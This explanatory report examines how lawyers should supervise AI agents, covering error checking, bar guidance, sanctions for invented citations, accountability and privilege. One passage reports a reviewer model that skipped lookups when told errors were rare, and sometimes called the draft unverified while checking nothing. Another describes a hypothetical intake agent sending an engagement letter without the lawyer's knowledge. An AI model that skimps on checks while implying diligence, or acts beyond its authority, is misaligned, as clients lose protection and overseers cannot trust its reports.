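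Williams gives three reasons why the method works. The documents form a fixed set, a person can decide at reasonable cost whether a sampled document is relevant, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so an estimated rate is a suitable answer. None of these holds for a bespoke memo. There is no set of discarded issues to sample from, checking whether the memo missed an issue may take as much work as writing it, and covering 80% of the risks isn't enough for a client if the other 20% include one that ends the deal.

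Statistical methods seem to apply to some generated documents, contrary to Williams's broader claim that they apply to none. A firm that produces 2,000 confidentiality agreements a year from similar instructions can audit a random sample and estimate how many contain an error. When an agent searches 5,000 contracts for change-of-control clauses, lawyers can likewise sample the contracts in which the agent reported none. Sampling doesn't work for a single document with no comparable set. When there are only 19 files, as in the Crestview sale, the lawyers can read them all.

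### Checking by a second model

A second model costs a few dollars to run, so by the checking rule it is worth running even if it catches few errors. It adds less if it misses the same errors as the first model. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when they miss the same ones.

In Litvak's experiment, running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Combining all the systems raised the number caught from 71 to 93 of the 100, so different models do catch some of the errors that others miss. But their misses still overlapped a lot. If the best system from each of the five companies had missed errors independently, all five would have missed only about two of the 100. Seven were missed even when Litvak pooled everything he ran. Each model a firm adds therefore catches fewer new errors than the one before, and the errors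 that remain are mostly omissions.

Two models can also both reject a genuine case if they rely only on the same incomplete database. Liu and colleagues' test of citation checkers included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't return. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, wrongly flagged 25%.

A person has to check every alarm, and only about two in five of GPT-5's were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, caught 63% of the planted errors to GPT-5's 84%, but 76% of its alarms were correct. If a lawyer needs five minutes per alarm at $600 an hour, confirming each real error costs about $120 with GPT-5 and $66 with Opus. Both amounts are tiny compared with a court sanction, so the checker that catches more errors is probably the better choice for a brief. But a long list of alarms can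 still make a checker not worth using. Litvak's systems together made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers, and he didn't measure how many were wrong.

A checking model can also skip checks when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, each with nine figures that Claude could look up in company filings. The instructions set a penalty for every lookup and a much larger one for any error that got through. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told Claude the true rate, no errors got through. When he falsely told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review.

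The reviewer model corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed the error only when it hadn't looked up such a line. Warning it to treat the drafter's track record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the record as unverified and then checked nothing. A firm that uses a model as a checker should therefore have its software require each lookup instead of letting the model decide how much to check.

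### Reviewers who rely on the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are common in law firms that have bought an agent to save time.

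In an earlier experiment, researchers gave management consultants a task chosen because it looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Anyone who timed the work without checking the answers would have counted this as a success. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

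Experienced readers can also miss invented material. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented decisions nor the trial judge caught them. The judge's order relied on them, and an appeal court later vacated it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case that Williams discusses, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

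The way an agent presents its work can reduce the problem. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a model's wrong advice, while explanations tied to checkable evidence made over-reliance less likely. Their debt-case assistant quotes the filings for that reason. A paragraph on why the Pinnacle clause is low risk may persuade a tired reviewer, but a link to the clause gives the reviewer a reason to read it.

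Over-reliance also undermines the checking rule, which treats the chance of an error and the chance of catching it as independent. If reviewers grow less careful as agents improve, the value of a check falls faster than the error rate. A firm can use Litvak's method to test its reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts, including a few deletions, and counting how many they catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the count is more likely to overstate than understate how well reviewers catch real errors.

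## The duty to supervise

Professional rules also govern how lawyers use an agent's work. In the United States, each state sets its own conduct rules for lawyers, and most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee explained in Formal Opinion 512 how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bars often use it as a starting point.

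### The general duties

Opinion 512 applies existing duties and adds no new ones. The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and how it fails, and to review what it produces. They don't need to know how a language model works inside. According to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a lawyer who picks a tool without looking into its accuracy or data-retention terms may already have breached this duty.

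The duty of confidentiality covers what a lawyer learns while representing a client. Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters this information into a tool that learns from its users' input, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. The duty of candour forbids false statements to a court and requires the lawyer to correct any that are made.

A lawyer's duty to supervise covers unlicensed assistants, such as paralegals, and outside suppliers. A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that an assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations, so an assistant's mistake doesn't by itself put a careful supervisor in breach. *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026), an article by the software company Filevine, calls the duty "absolute", which is right only in the sense that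 a lawyer can't delegate it.

Filevine also says Opinion 512 sets a stricter test, under which a lawyer who can't explain how a tool reached its output can't supervise it. The opinion's passages on competence and supervision contain no such test. Few lawyers could pass it, since even the makers of AI models don't fully understand how the models work. A lawyer can still check the output against the contract or the case.

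### Less checking for familiar tools

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all after checking the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and finding them accurate. More controversially, the opinion suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

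The contract example resembles the sampling that courts accept in document review, and it has the same limits. If a lawyer tests 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%, or about 60 bad summaries in a set of 1,000 contracts. The lawyer also has to draw the test contracts from the same set, or from one very like it.

Past experience with a tool is much weaker evidence of its reliability than a test. A lawyer who has used a research tool for a year without opening the cases it cites does not know how often it was wrong. Even the specialised research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 often hallucinated. Experience also goes out of date when the supplier changes the underlying model, which is why the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers to reassess their tools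 periodically.

The state bars' recent guidance gives lawyers less room to rely on AI output without checking it. Alabama advises lawyers to verify every AI-generated citation in a legal database and to give an AI draft the same substantive review as a new associate's first draft. California holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs". Read literally, that would rule out checking only a sample of the results from a large contract search, and the guidance doesn't mention sampling.

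### New guidance on agents

The ABA mainly had tools that produce text in mind when it wrote Opinion 512. An agent with an email account or a court filing login can also take actions, some of which can't be undone. The California Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider the subject in August 2025, according to a bar staff report. The 2026 guidance is the response.

The bar's guidance tells lawyers not to let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise represent a client "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review", but it doesn't define "meaningful". Agents may not send client information outside the firm by themselves unless the firm has appropriate safeguards and human review. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court. The more freedom an agent has, the more oversight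 the lawyer owes. The bar has also proposed amendments to the conduct rules, on which public comment closed on 4 May 2026, according to Dent (2026), *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a law firm may let chatbots and agents talk to potential clients, and answers "Yes, qualified." It gives the example of an agent whose goal is to turn a visitor into a client. To reach that goal, the agent might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, a person who reasonably believes that a lawyer represents them is a client, so the firm could acquire a client it never meant to take on. An agent could also collect confidential facts that bar the firm from acting for the other side, or press for business from someone too distressed to make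 a sound decision, when a human might notice the distress.

The opinion therefore recommends clear disclaimers, an automatic alert to a responsible lawyer and a prompt review of each conversation, which trained staff may do. For actions the agent takes on its own, such as sending a letter, it describes lawyer approval as "prudent". So an Oregon firm can let an agent hold a live conversation that a person reads only afterwards, as long as the lawyer interviews the prospective client before taking the case.

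Alabama's guidance is the strictest of the three on paper. It advises lawyers to:

- set up a documented human checkpoint before an agent takes any action on a client's matter;
- define in writing what the agent may do autonomously;
- audit its activity logs regularly;
- never delegate legal judgment, negotiation or strategic decisions to AI.

The first two items are compatible if "action" means a step with effects outside the firm, such as an email or a filing, and the autonomous tasks are internal ones, such as reading and drafting. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since an agent that needs permission for every action does nothing autonomously.

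The bars also disagree about what an agent is. Alabama treats AI as a non-lawyer assistant, like a paralegal. Oregon instead frames the duty as supervising the company that provides the service, according to *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a post on NWSidebar, a blog for Washington State lawyers. California relies on the duty of competence, which it reads as requiring lawyers to supervise "technological agents". Taken alone, Oregon's approach would have the lawyer examine a vendor's references, security and contract terms, which would not stop the agent from sending a bad email. Oregon's separate advice on reviewing conversations fills most of that gap. Under any of these approaches, the lawyer is still responsible for the result.

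### An agent that negotiates overnight

Suppose the buyer's lawyer in the Crestview deal wants Pinnacle, the software licensor, to agree that the licence will stay exclusive after the sale. At 6 p.m. in New York, the lawyer gives an agent an email account, the draft amendment and authority to offer up to $200,000, and asks it to agree a text with Pinnacle's lawyers in Singapore by morning. The lawyer could supervise the agent in three ways.

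The lawyer could check every output, but would have to read each email before the agent sends it to catch a mistake in time. A memo can be checked the next day because it has no effect until someone relies on it, whereas an email takes effect when Pinnacle reads it. The lawyer would therefore have to stay up all night or let the agent's replies wait until morning. If the lawyer read the emails at 7 a.m., after they had been sent, the agent might already have revealed the $200,000 ceiling or accepted a new limit on Pinnacle's liability.

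The second way is to approve only the consequential steps. The agent could read Pinnacle's replies, compare them with the licence and draft answers freely, but it would need the lawyer's permission to make an offer or concede a point. This takes far less of the lawyer's time, but someone has to decide in advance which steps are consequential. A question such as "Would Pinnacle prefer a one-off payment to a higher royalty?" would reveal to the other side that the buyer is ready to pay, even though it looks harmless. Filevine avoids the problem by holding every email to a client, an opponent or a court until a person clicks to release it. For an overnight negotiation, that amounts to checking every output.

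Third, the lawyer could set limits beforehand and audit the log afterwards. Limits in the agent's instructions hold only if the model follows them. The harness can enforce some limits more reliably, for example by blocking any message to an address outside Pinnacle's law firm or any attachment other than the amendment. It could also block figures above $200,000, though a simple filter might miss "a quarter of a million". No filter can reliably stop an agent from revealing that the buyer is in a hurry. A statement in every message that nothing is binding until the client signs would prevent an accidental agreement, but the other side would still have any information the agent had disclosed.

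The time needed for different kinds of supervision varies most when a firm has many negotiations. Suppose an agent handles 200 confidentiality agreements a month with 20 outgoing emails each, and reading an email takes two minutes. Checking all 4,000 emails would take about 133 hours. Approving two consequential steps in each negotiation would take about 13 hours, as would reading the complete record of 20 negotiations chosen at random. Even if the lawyer found no errors in that sample, up to about 15% of the other negotiations could still contain one. Approval is the better use of the 13 hours if the firm can identify the risky steps, but reading a random sample can turn up risks nobody thought of.

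On the Pinnacle deal, the published guidance leaves the agent little freedom. Alabama's advice against delegating negotiation would rule out the whole plan. In California, the agent would be acting for the client and sending the client's information to an outsider, so the lawyer would need both safeguards and human review. The guidance doesn't specify that a person must review each email before the agent sends it, but a lawyer who must approve all outputs can hardly do so after they are sent. Relying only on limits and an audit would therefore be risky. Before going to bed, a cautious lawyer could have the agent draft a reply to each of Pinnacle's likely positions, approve those replies, and let the agent send only those, leaving anything unexpected until morning.

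Filevine and Alabama both recommend keeping a log, and a lawyer accused of poor supervision will need it. But Alabama warns that an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain prompts and interaction logs through discovery. A log of the Pinnacle talks might show how much the buyer was willing to pay and why.

### When a signature is supervision

Signing a court paper is the most familiar form of approval. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judges assess that inquiry as of the moment of signing, so a later correction doesn't undo a breach. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer's corrected brief still contained false statements of law. Vice Chancellor Will wrote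 that a signature "is not a procedural formality" and that a lawyer can't meet the duty of inquiry by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program.

A lawyer's signature on a brief doesn't always mean that the lawyer has checked it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a lawyer sued the city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer who served as the local counsel that out-of-state lawyers need to appear there. Both sides filed briefs citing cases that AI had made up. The plaintiff's local counsel had discussed the substance of the drafts but hadn't looked at the citations. The city's local counsel hadn't seen the briefs. He had let his co-counsel add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and she did so again.

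A signature shows the court who is responsible for a document, even if the signer never read it. It is also supposed to show that the signer made a reasonable inquiry, but in this case it did not. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp".

The same can happen with a release button. If the Pinnacle agent has 40 emails waiting at 7 a.m. and the lawyer releases them all in five minutes, the lawyer spends an average of seven and a half seconds on each. The firm's records would show 40 approvals. Whether those approvals count as supervision depends on whether the lawyer had the earlier correspondence and the licence at hand, had time to read them, and could realistically have refused to release an email.

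Will's order in *Leiske* shows what a court might ask. She told the lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools they had used to check citations, and whether lawyers had verified the cited text. She also asked whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. A firm that keeps no record of these things will struggle to show that anyone supervised its AI-assisted work.

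A written policy doesn't prove supervision either. The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner at her firm and ignored its rule on verification, which Judge Aycock treated as a sign of bad faith. The partner had also used an AI research tool knowing that it wasn't built to cover Mississippi law. She argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake, but the judge rejected this because getting the law right that way was, in another court's words, "a stroke of pure luck".

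### Who pays when supervision fails

Courts have recently had to divide blame between local counsel and other lawyers on the same side. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania sanctioned a New York lawyer who had drafted a faulty brief. In November, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

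| Court | Local counsel | Other lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, January | no fine | fine for the lawyer who drafted the brief |
| Mississippi, June | $1,000 each, removed from the case | $2,500 and $3,500, barred from the court for two years |
| Delaware, November | breach but no fine | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers |

Courts seem to treat the breach and the penalty separately. Receiving a brief late didn't excuse the Delaware local counsel from the duty to check it, and not using AI didn't excuse the two Mississippi lawyers. But a lawyer who didn't create the error and admits the lapse can expect a lighter penalty. This is fair to the individuals, though it also weakens the deterrent against signing without reading. Judge Aycock went further than the other two courts because out-of-state lawyers reach Mississippi's courts through local counsel, and she regarded oversight as a core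 part of that role.

Fines of this size may do little to change habits. The plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer in the Mississippi case apologised in court on 20 January 2026. In March she filed two more documents citing invented legal authority, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, and the court there sanctioned her in April. Judge Aycock concluded that the January apology hadn't been sincere. Courts can also suspend lawyers from practising before them. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in a precedential order on 3 June.

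Firms have sometimes escaped a penalty. Delaware's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, and Will ordered the firm in *Leiske* to explain its policies and training. But in November the court penalised only the lawyer, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

The harm to clients can be greater than the size of the fines would indicate. In Mississippi, the court cancelled the trial, removed all four lawyers, and gave the plaintiff and the city 60 days to find new ones. The plaintiff would lose the case if he neither found a lawyer nor chose to represent himself. Sometimes a client shares the blame. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon lawsuit between family members over a winery, in which three briefs contained 15 fake citations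 and eight invented quotations. One of the clients may have helped generate them with an AI tool, and the court sanctioned that client as well as the lawyers.

These decisions all concern court filings, where a rule holds signers responsible for what they sign. No such rule covers the Crestview report, but the general duties of competence and supervision still apply to it.

### England: Ayinde and Mazur

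English courts have put more emphasis on the responsibility of the people who run law firms. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a local council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the judges found it extraordinary that his solicitor had relied on him for legal research rather than the reverse.

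The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work. The judges referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. They thought more guidance alone wouldn't solve the problem, and said managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure that everyone complies. In future cases, the court will ask whether they did. A firm that gives its staff an agent and a policy document but never checks how they use either would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

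*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a case about human staff, bears on how far supervision can substitute for a licence. Under English law, only authorised people, such as solicitors, may conduct litigation, which includes starting a claim and taking the formal steps in it. A law firm sued two former clients over unpaid fees, and the firm it hired to bring the claim gave the case to an employee who wasn't a practising solicitor. In September 2025, the High Court held that such employees could help a solicitor conduct litigation but couldn't conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. The ruling alarmed firms whose unlicensed staff handle large numbers of routine claims, and the professional body for legal executives appealed.

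The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Unlicensed staff may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer as long as that lawyer keeps responsibility for the tasks and properly directs and supervises them. In law, the lawyer is then conducting the litigation. The court left the details to the regulators but accepted that the right degree of control depends on the work. Some steps may need approval in advance, while lighter checks may be enough for routine ones.

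Neither ruling settles what an agent may do, since the law they interpret deals with people, but the Court of Appeal's reasoning would be easier to extend to agents. The High Court looked at who was actually running the case, a role an agent could never have qualified for. The Court of Appeal looked at who directs the work and is responsible for it, and a solicitor could do both for an agent. The solicitor would need real control over the agent's work, though. A firm that let an agent issue hundreds of debt claims a week under one solicitor's name would have to show how that solicitor decided which claims to read before they went out.

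## The argument that someone must answer for the work

A lawyer who uses an agent still has to answer for the result, and many lawyers expect this to keep them in work however good agents become. Jay Harrington, who runs a marketing agency for lawyers, makes the case on LexBlog. He accepts that AI will make legal analysis abundant and nearly free. He thinks clients will still need someone to tell them whether the analysis is right and to bear the consequences if it isn't. His reasoning depends on four claims:

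1. Clients pay for someone to answer for legal advice, as well as for the advice itself.
2. Only a licensed, insured person can do that.
3. The law reserves the position for lawyers.
4. The reservation will last.

The argument depends on all four. A client might badly want someone to answer for the work and still not need a lawyer, if an insurer or a software company could fill that role.

### Which clients pay for it

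In *The accountability premium* (LLRX, March 2026), Jordan Furlong, who writes about the future of the legal profession, finds the argument strong for some clients. As AI makes drafts cheap, he expects lawyers to compete less on what they can write and more on how much assurance they can credibly give. He cites Alex Su, who argues that in high-stakes matters clients often pay mainly to pass a serious risk to an institution they trust.

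But few clients have that much risk to pass on. Most legal problems are things like unpaid invoices, expiring leases and difficult neighbours, and Furlong thinks top-grade assurance is a luxury for the people who have them. If they don't hire an expensive lawyer, they usually do nothing, handle the problem themselves, ask a friend or download a form. Even among large clients, the argument applies mainly to a handful of famous firms, since a newcomer has no reputation to put behind the work.

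Some people in the middle of the market pay for a limited amount of backing from a lawyer. The newsletter Brainyacts describes a Florida homeowner, Robert Castro, who used ChatGPT to price and market his house and to draft the documents. He hired a lawyer to review the contracts, and the house sold for $955,000. In England, a new firm called Conclusive Legal sells such backing to businesses, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). AI produces the first drafts and a solicitor checks everything that leaves the firm. A document review starts at £295 for up to ten pages, including a 15-minute call. The founder says she is aiming at people who now use AI without the protection of regulation and insurance. The fee covers the solicitor's check as well as accountability, so it doesn't show what clients would pay for accountability alone.

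### Liability, responsibility and reassurance

Answering for work can mean three things. Liability is a duty to pay for a loss. Responsibility means a particular person has to explain what they did and can lose their licence over it. Reassurance is the confidence a client has before anything goes wrong.

Lawyers aren't the only ones who can accept liability for legal work. Furlong notes that Microsoft and Google already promise to cover some copyright claims against customers who use their paid AI services, and that a company called Armilla markets liability insurance for AI and a warranty against specified failures. He imagines a chatbot detecting that a request has legal consequences and offering, for a small extra fee, a set amount of cover if its answer causes a loss. He wouldn't welcome this, because it could spread flawed legal documents even if every user were compensated.

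Such cover could be better than a claim against a lawyer, because a client who sues for negligence has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that this caused the loss. A warranty could pay out whenever the specified failure happened, whoever was at fault.

For now, buyers have little cover if an AI agent makes a mistake. The copyright promises wouldn't help a buyer whose agent missed a termination right. Harrington notes that suppliers of AI tools mostly disclaim warranties and limit damages to the fees paid, so a client with a $300 subscription might recover $300. Mack reports that insurers have pulled back from AI risk and contractual indemnities have shrunk (*Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure*, 2026). Insurers have good reason to be careful, because thousands of customers may rely on the same model and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once,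 whereas lawyers mostly make their mistakes separately.

Some insurance policies now exclude losses "arising out of AI". The commentator shyanming argues in *The Underwriting Variable* that cover will then depend on whether a licensed person made the decision that caused the loss. That would help the lawyers' case, but only for lawyers who make the decisions themselves. A lawyer who passed on an agent's report unread might also be uninsured.

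These gaps may not last. Harrington himself names two signs of a fundamental change: malpractice insurers expressly covering AI-generated work, and software companies taking responsibility for what their products write. England has arguably come close to the first, since every law firm there must carry a minimum level of insurance and some now sell AI-drafted documents.

Responsibility is harder to hand over to an AI agent than the work itself. An insurer can pay for the loss caused by a faulty report but can't explain why the report left out a contract. A regulator can't strike off a model, though a company can lose its licence if the law requires it to hold one. Supporters of professional discipline also expect it to prevent errors, because a lawyer who could lose their career has a reason to be careful. The small fines American courts have imposed for invented citations suggest this effect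 can be weak.

### An unpaid invoice and a billion-dollar merger

The value of having someone answer for the work depends heavily on the job. Suppose agents improve until they make a serious error in 1% of jobs, the same rate as lawyers. A client who hires a lawyer then gets someone to answer for the errors, but no extra accuracy.

If a freelancer is claiming £7,000 for an unpaid invoice and there is a 1% chance of a serious error that loses the whole claim, the average loss is £70. Suing a lawyer is uncertain, but if it recovers half of such losses on average, the right to sue is worth about £35. In a billion-dollar merger where a serious error would cost the buyer $50 million, the same 1% chance gives an average loss of $500,000, and the right to sue is worth about $250,000.

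Cautious clients would pay more than the average loss to be rid of the risk. But for the invoice, even twice the £35 would buy only a few minutes of a solicitor's time. The $250,000 would buy several hundred hours, but it is a payment for carrying risk. Much of it would go to the law firm's insurer, and an insurer could sell the same cover directly. Liability alone would therefore pay for very little legal work.

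Having a lawyer answer for the work adds almost nothing for the freelancer, who wants the money and is unlikely to spend months on a complaint to a regulator. It matters a great deal in the merger, because the buyer's directors may have to justify the deal to shareholders or a judge. Delaware's company law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care, and an agent probably would not count as one. Directors therefore have a reason to want a law firm to take responsibility for the advice, even if an agent wrote all of it.

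A well-known firm's name also reassures a nervous board before it votes, but a freelancer paying a few pounds for a reminder letter has little need of that reassurance. So the claim that clients will pay for a lawyer who must answer for the work seems strongest where the client's decision-makers will have to defend what they did. Such work is valuable, but there isn't much of it. Furlong adds that clients may choose to carry more of the risk themselves, a possibility that lawyers tend to overlook.

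### Who may practise law and who may own a law firm

A freelancer who doesn't need a lawyer may still find that nobody else is allowed to help. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two kinds of American rule that protect the profession. One kind, unauthorised practice rules, makes it illegal, and in some places a felony, for an unlicensed person to apply legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances. An unlicensed person could normally explain what a change-of-control clause is, but could not tell Crestview's landlord what to do about the one in its lease. People may represent themselves, but that exemption doesn't cover a friend who drafts their court papers.

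Ownership rules limit who may share in legal fees, and in most states only lawyers can own a law firm. Supporters of the rules fear that outside owners would press lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. Gillian Hadfield, whose work Curl and colleagues draw on, argues that the rules keep small firms inefficient. She cites a 2017 survey in which lawyers spent 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and collected payment for 1.6 hours. At the average rate of $260 an hour, that comes to $52 for each hour worked, and Curl and colleagues estimate that lawyers effectively received $25 to $40. Hadfield thinks a large business with central billing and marketing could offer legal services for $30 to $50 an hour.

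Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that many states once let almost anyone act as a lawyer. An 1842 New Hampshire law gave the right to every citizen over 21. Other states were stricter. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the rule protected the litigant from the ignorance of "pretenders". In 1917, after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for business outside the courtroom, Illinois also banned corporations from providing legal services. Restrictions on legal practice have thus served both to protect clients and to keep out rivals.

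LegalZoom has spent years in court over the automated legal documents it sells online. Customers sued it in Missouri in 2011, citing its promise to take over after they answered a few simple questions, and the company agreed to compensate them and change its business. In 2015, North Carolina's bar obtained a judgment that set conditions on its service. Trademark lawyers sued it in California in 2017, and a customer in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024. These suits made automation riskier and more expensive without stopping it.

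### Why a defendant's chats with Claude weren't privileged

Clients also normally need to consult a lawyer to get attorney-client privilege, which lets them keep confidential legal advice from an opponent or the government. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York had to decide whether the privilege covers advice from an AI system.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. His lawyers claimed privilege but conceded that they hadn't told him to use Claude.

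Rakoff (2026) ruled for the government in *United States v. Heppner*, holding that attorney-client privilege didn't protect Heppner's chats with Claude. Claude isn't an attorney, and he found that this alone defeated the claim, since privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use them for training and disclose them to others. He considered it a closer question whether Heppner sought legal advice. Because Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. A separate doctrine protects documents prepared for a lawsuit by a lawyer or at the lawyer's request, but it didn't apply because Heppner had acted on his own.

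This is probably the best support for the claim that the law reserves something for lawyers, because it would hold even if Claude's advice had been perfect. Better privacy terms would resolve the problem of confidentiality but not that of the licence. A company that asked an agent whether it had breached a contract might have to show the answer to the other side in a later lawsuit.

However, a lawyer may be able to secure privilege by directing a client to use AI, without doing the analysis. Rakoff suggested that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent, and privilege could then have applied.

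Other judges may not follow Rakoff. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* reports that a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which also concerned a litigant's own use of AI. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. They fear the ruling will discourage people from getting legal help from AI. The risk falls mostly on people without a lawyer, who have nobody to direct their use of AI.

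### Suits and bills over chatbots

Courts haven't yet settled whether a chatbot can practise law without a licence. The main test is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's suit against OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, which was still pending in October 2026. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, and that he told her she had signed away the right. She then allegedly gave ChatGPT their correspondence, asked whether he had been gaslighting her, and dismissed her lawyers after it replied that he had.

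Nippon's complaint against OpenAI alleges that a litigant filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, followed by a new lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. One filing allegedly cited an invented case. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

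OpenAI describes ChatGPT as useful for people who represent themselves. It also argues that the software only predicts text and so can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims of interference and abetting require. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to benefit from two conflicting positions. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for the product it makes, whatever the chatbot intended. Nippon has also quoted OpenAI's own account of its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI describes the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

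Nippon sued under the nineteenth-century law on unlicensed individuals and left out the 1917 ban on corporations, which looks like the better fit. If it loses, we might therefore learn little about whether an AI company can practise law. A win would strengthen the reservation of legal work to lawyers, but it would also make a software company answer for legal work, and the accountability argument depends on the assumption that only lawyers can answer for it. Nippon, which is seeking compensation, is the user's opponent, so ordinary insurance for users would not help people in its position.

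New York legislators are considering a more direct rule. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the bill would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice of law, or of certain other professions, if a person gave it. Users could sue for their losses, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. The bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology. A charity could therefore be liable for a debt-advice chatbot it built on someone else's model.

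*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) accepts that a chatbot with a made-up bar number is a real danger, but objects that the bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and advice begins. Senators have amended the bill, and it went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

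### Protecting consumers or shutting them out

The best defence of the licensing rules is that clients can't easily tell good legal help from bad. Curl and colleagues call legal services "credence goods", whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards, because a client who loses a case rarely knows whether the lawyer was to blame. A licence sets a minimum standard for people who can't check for themselves. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre is an example, because she abandoned a lawyer's correct advice for a chatbot's more welcome answer.

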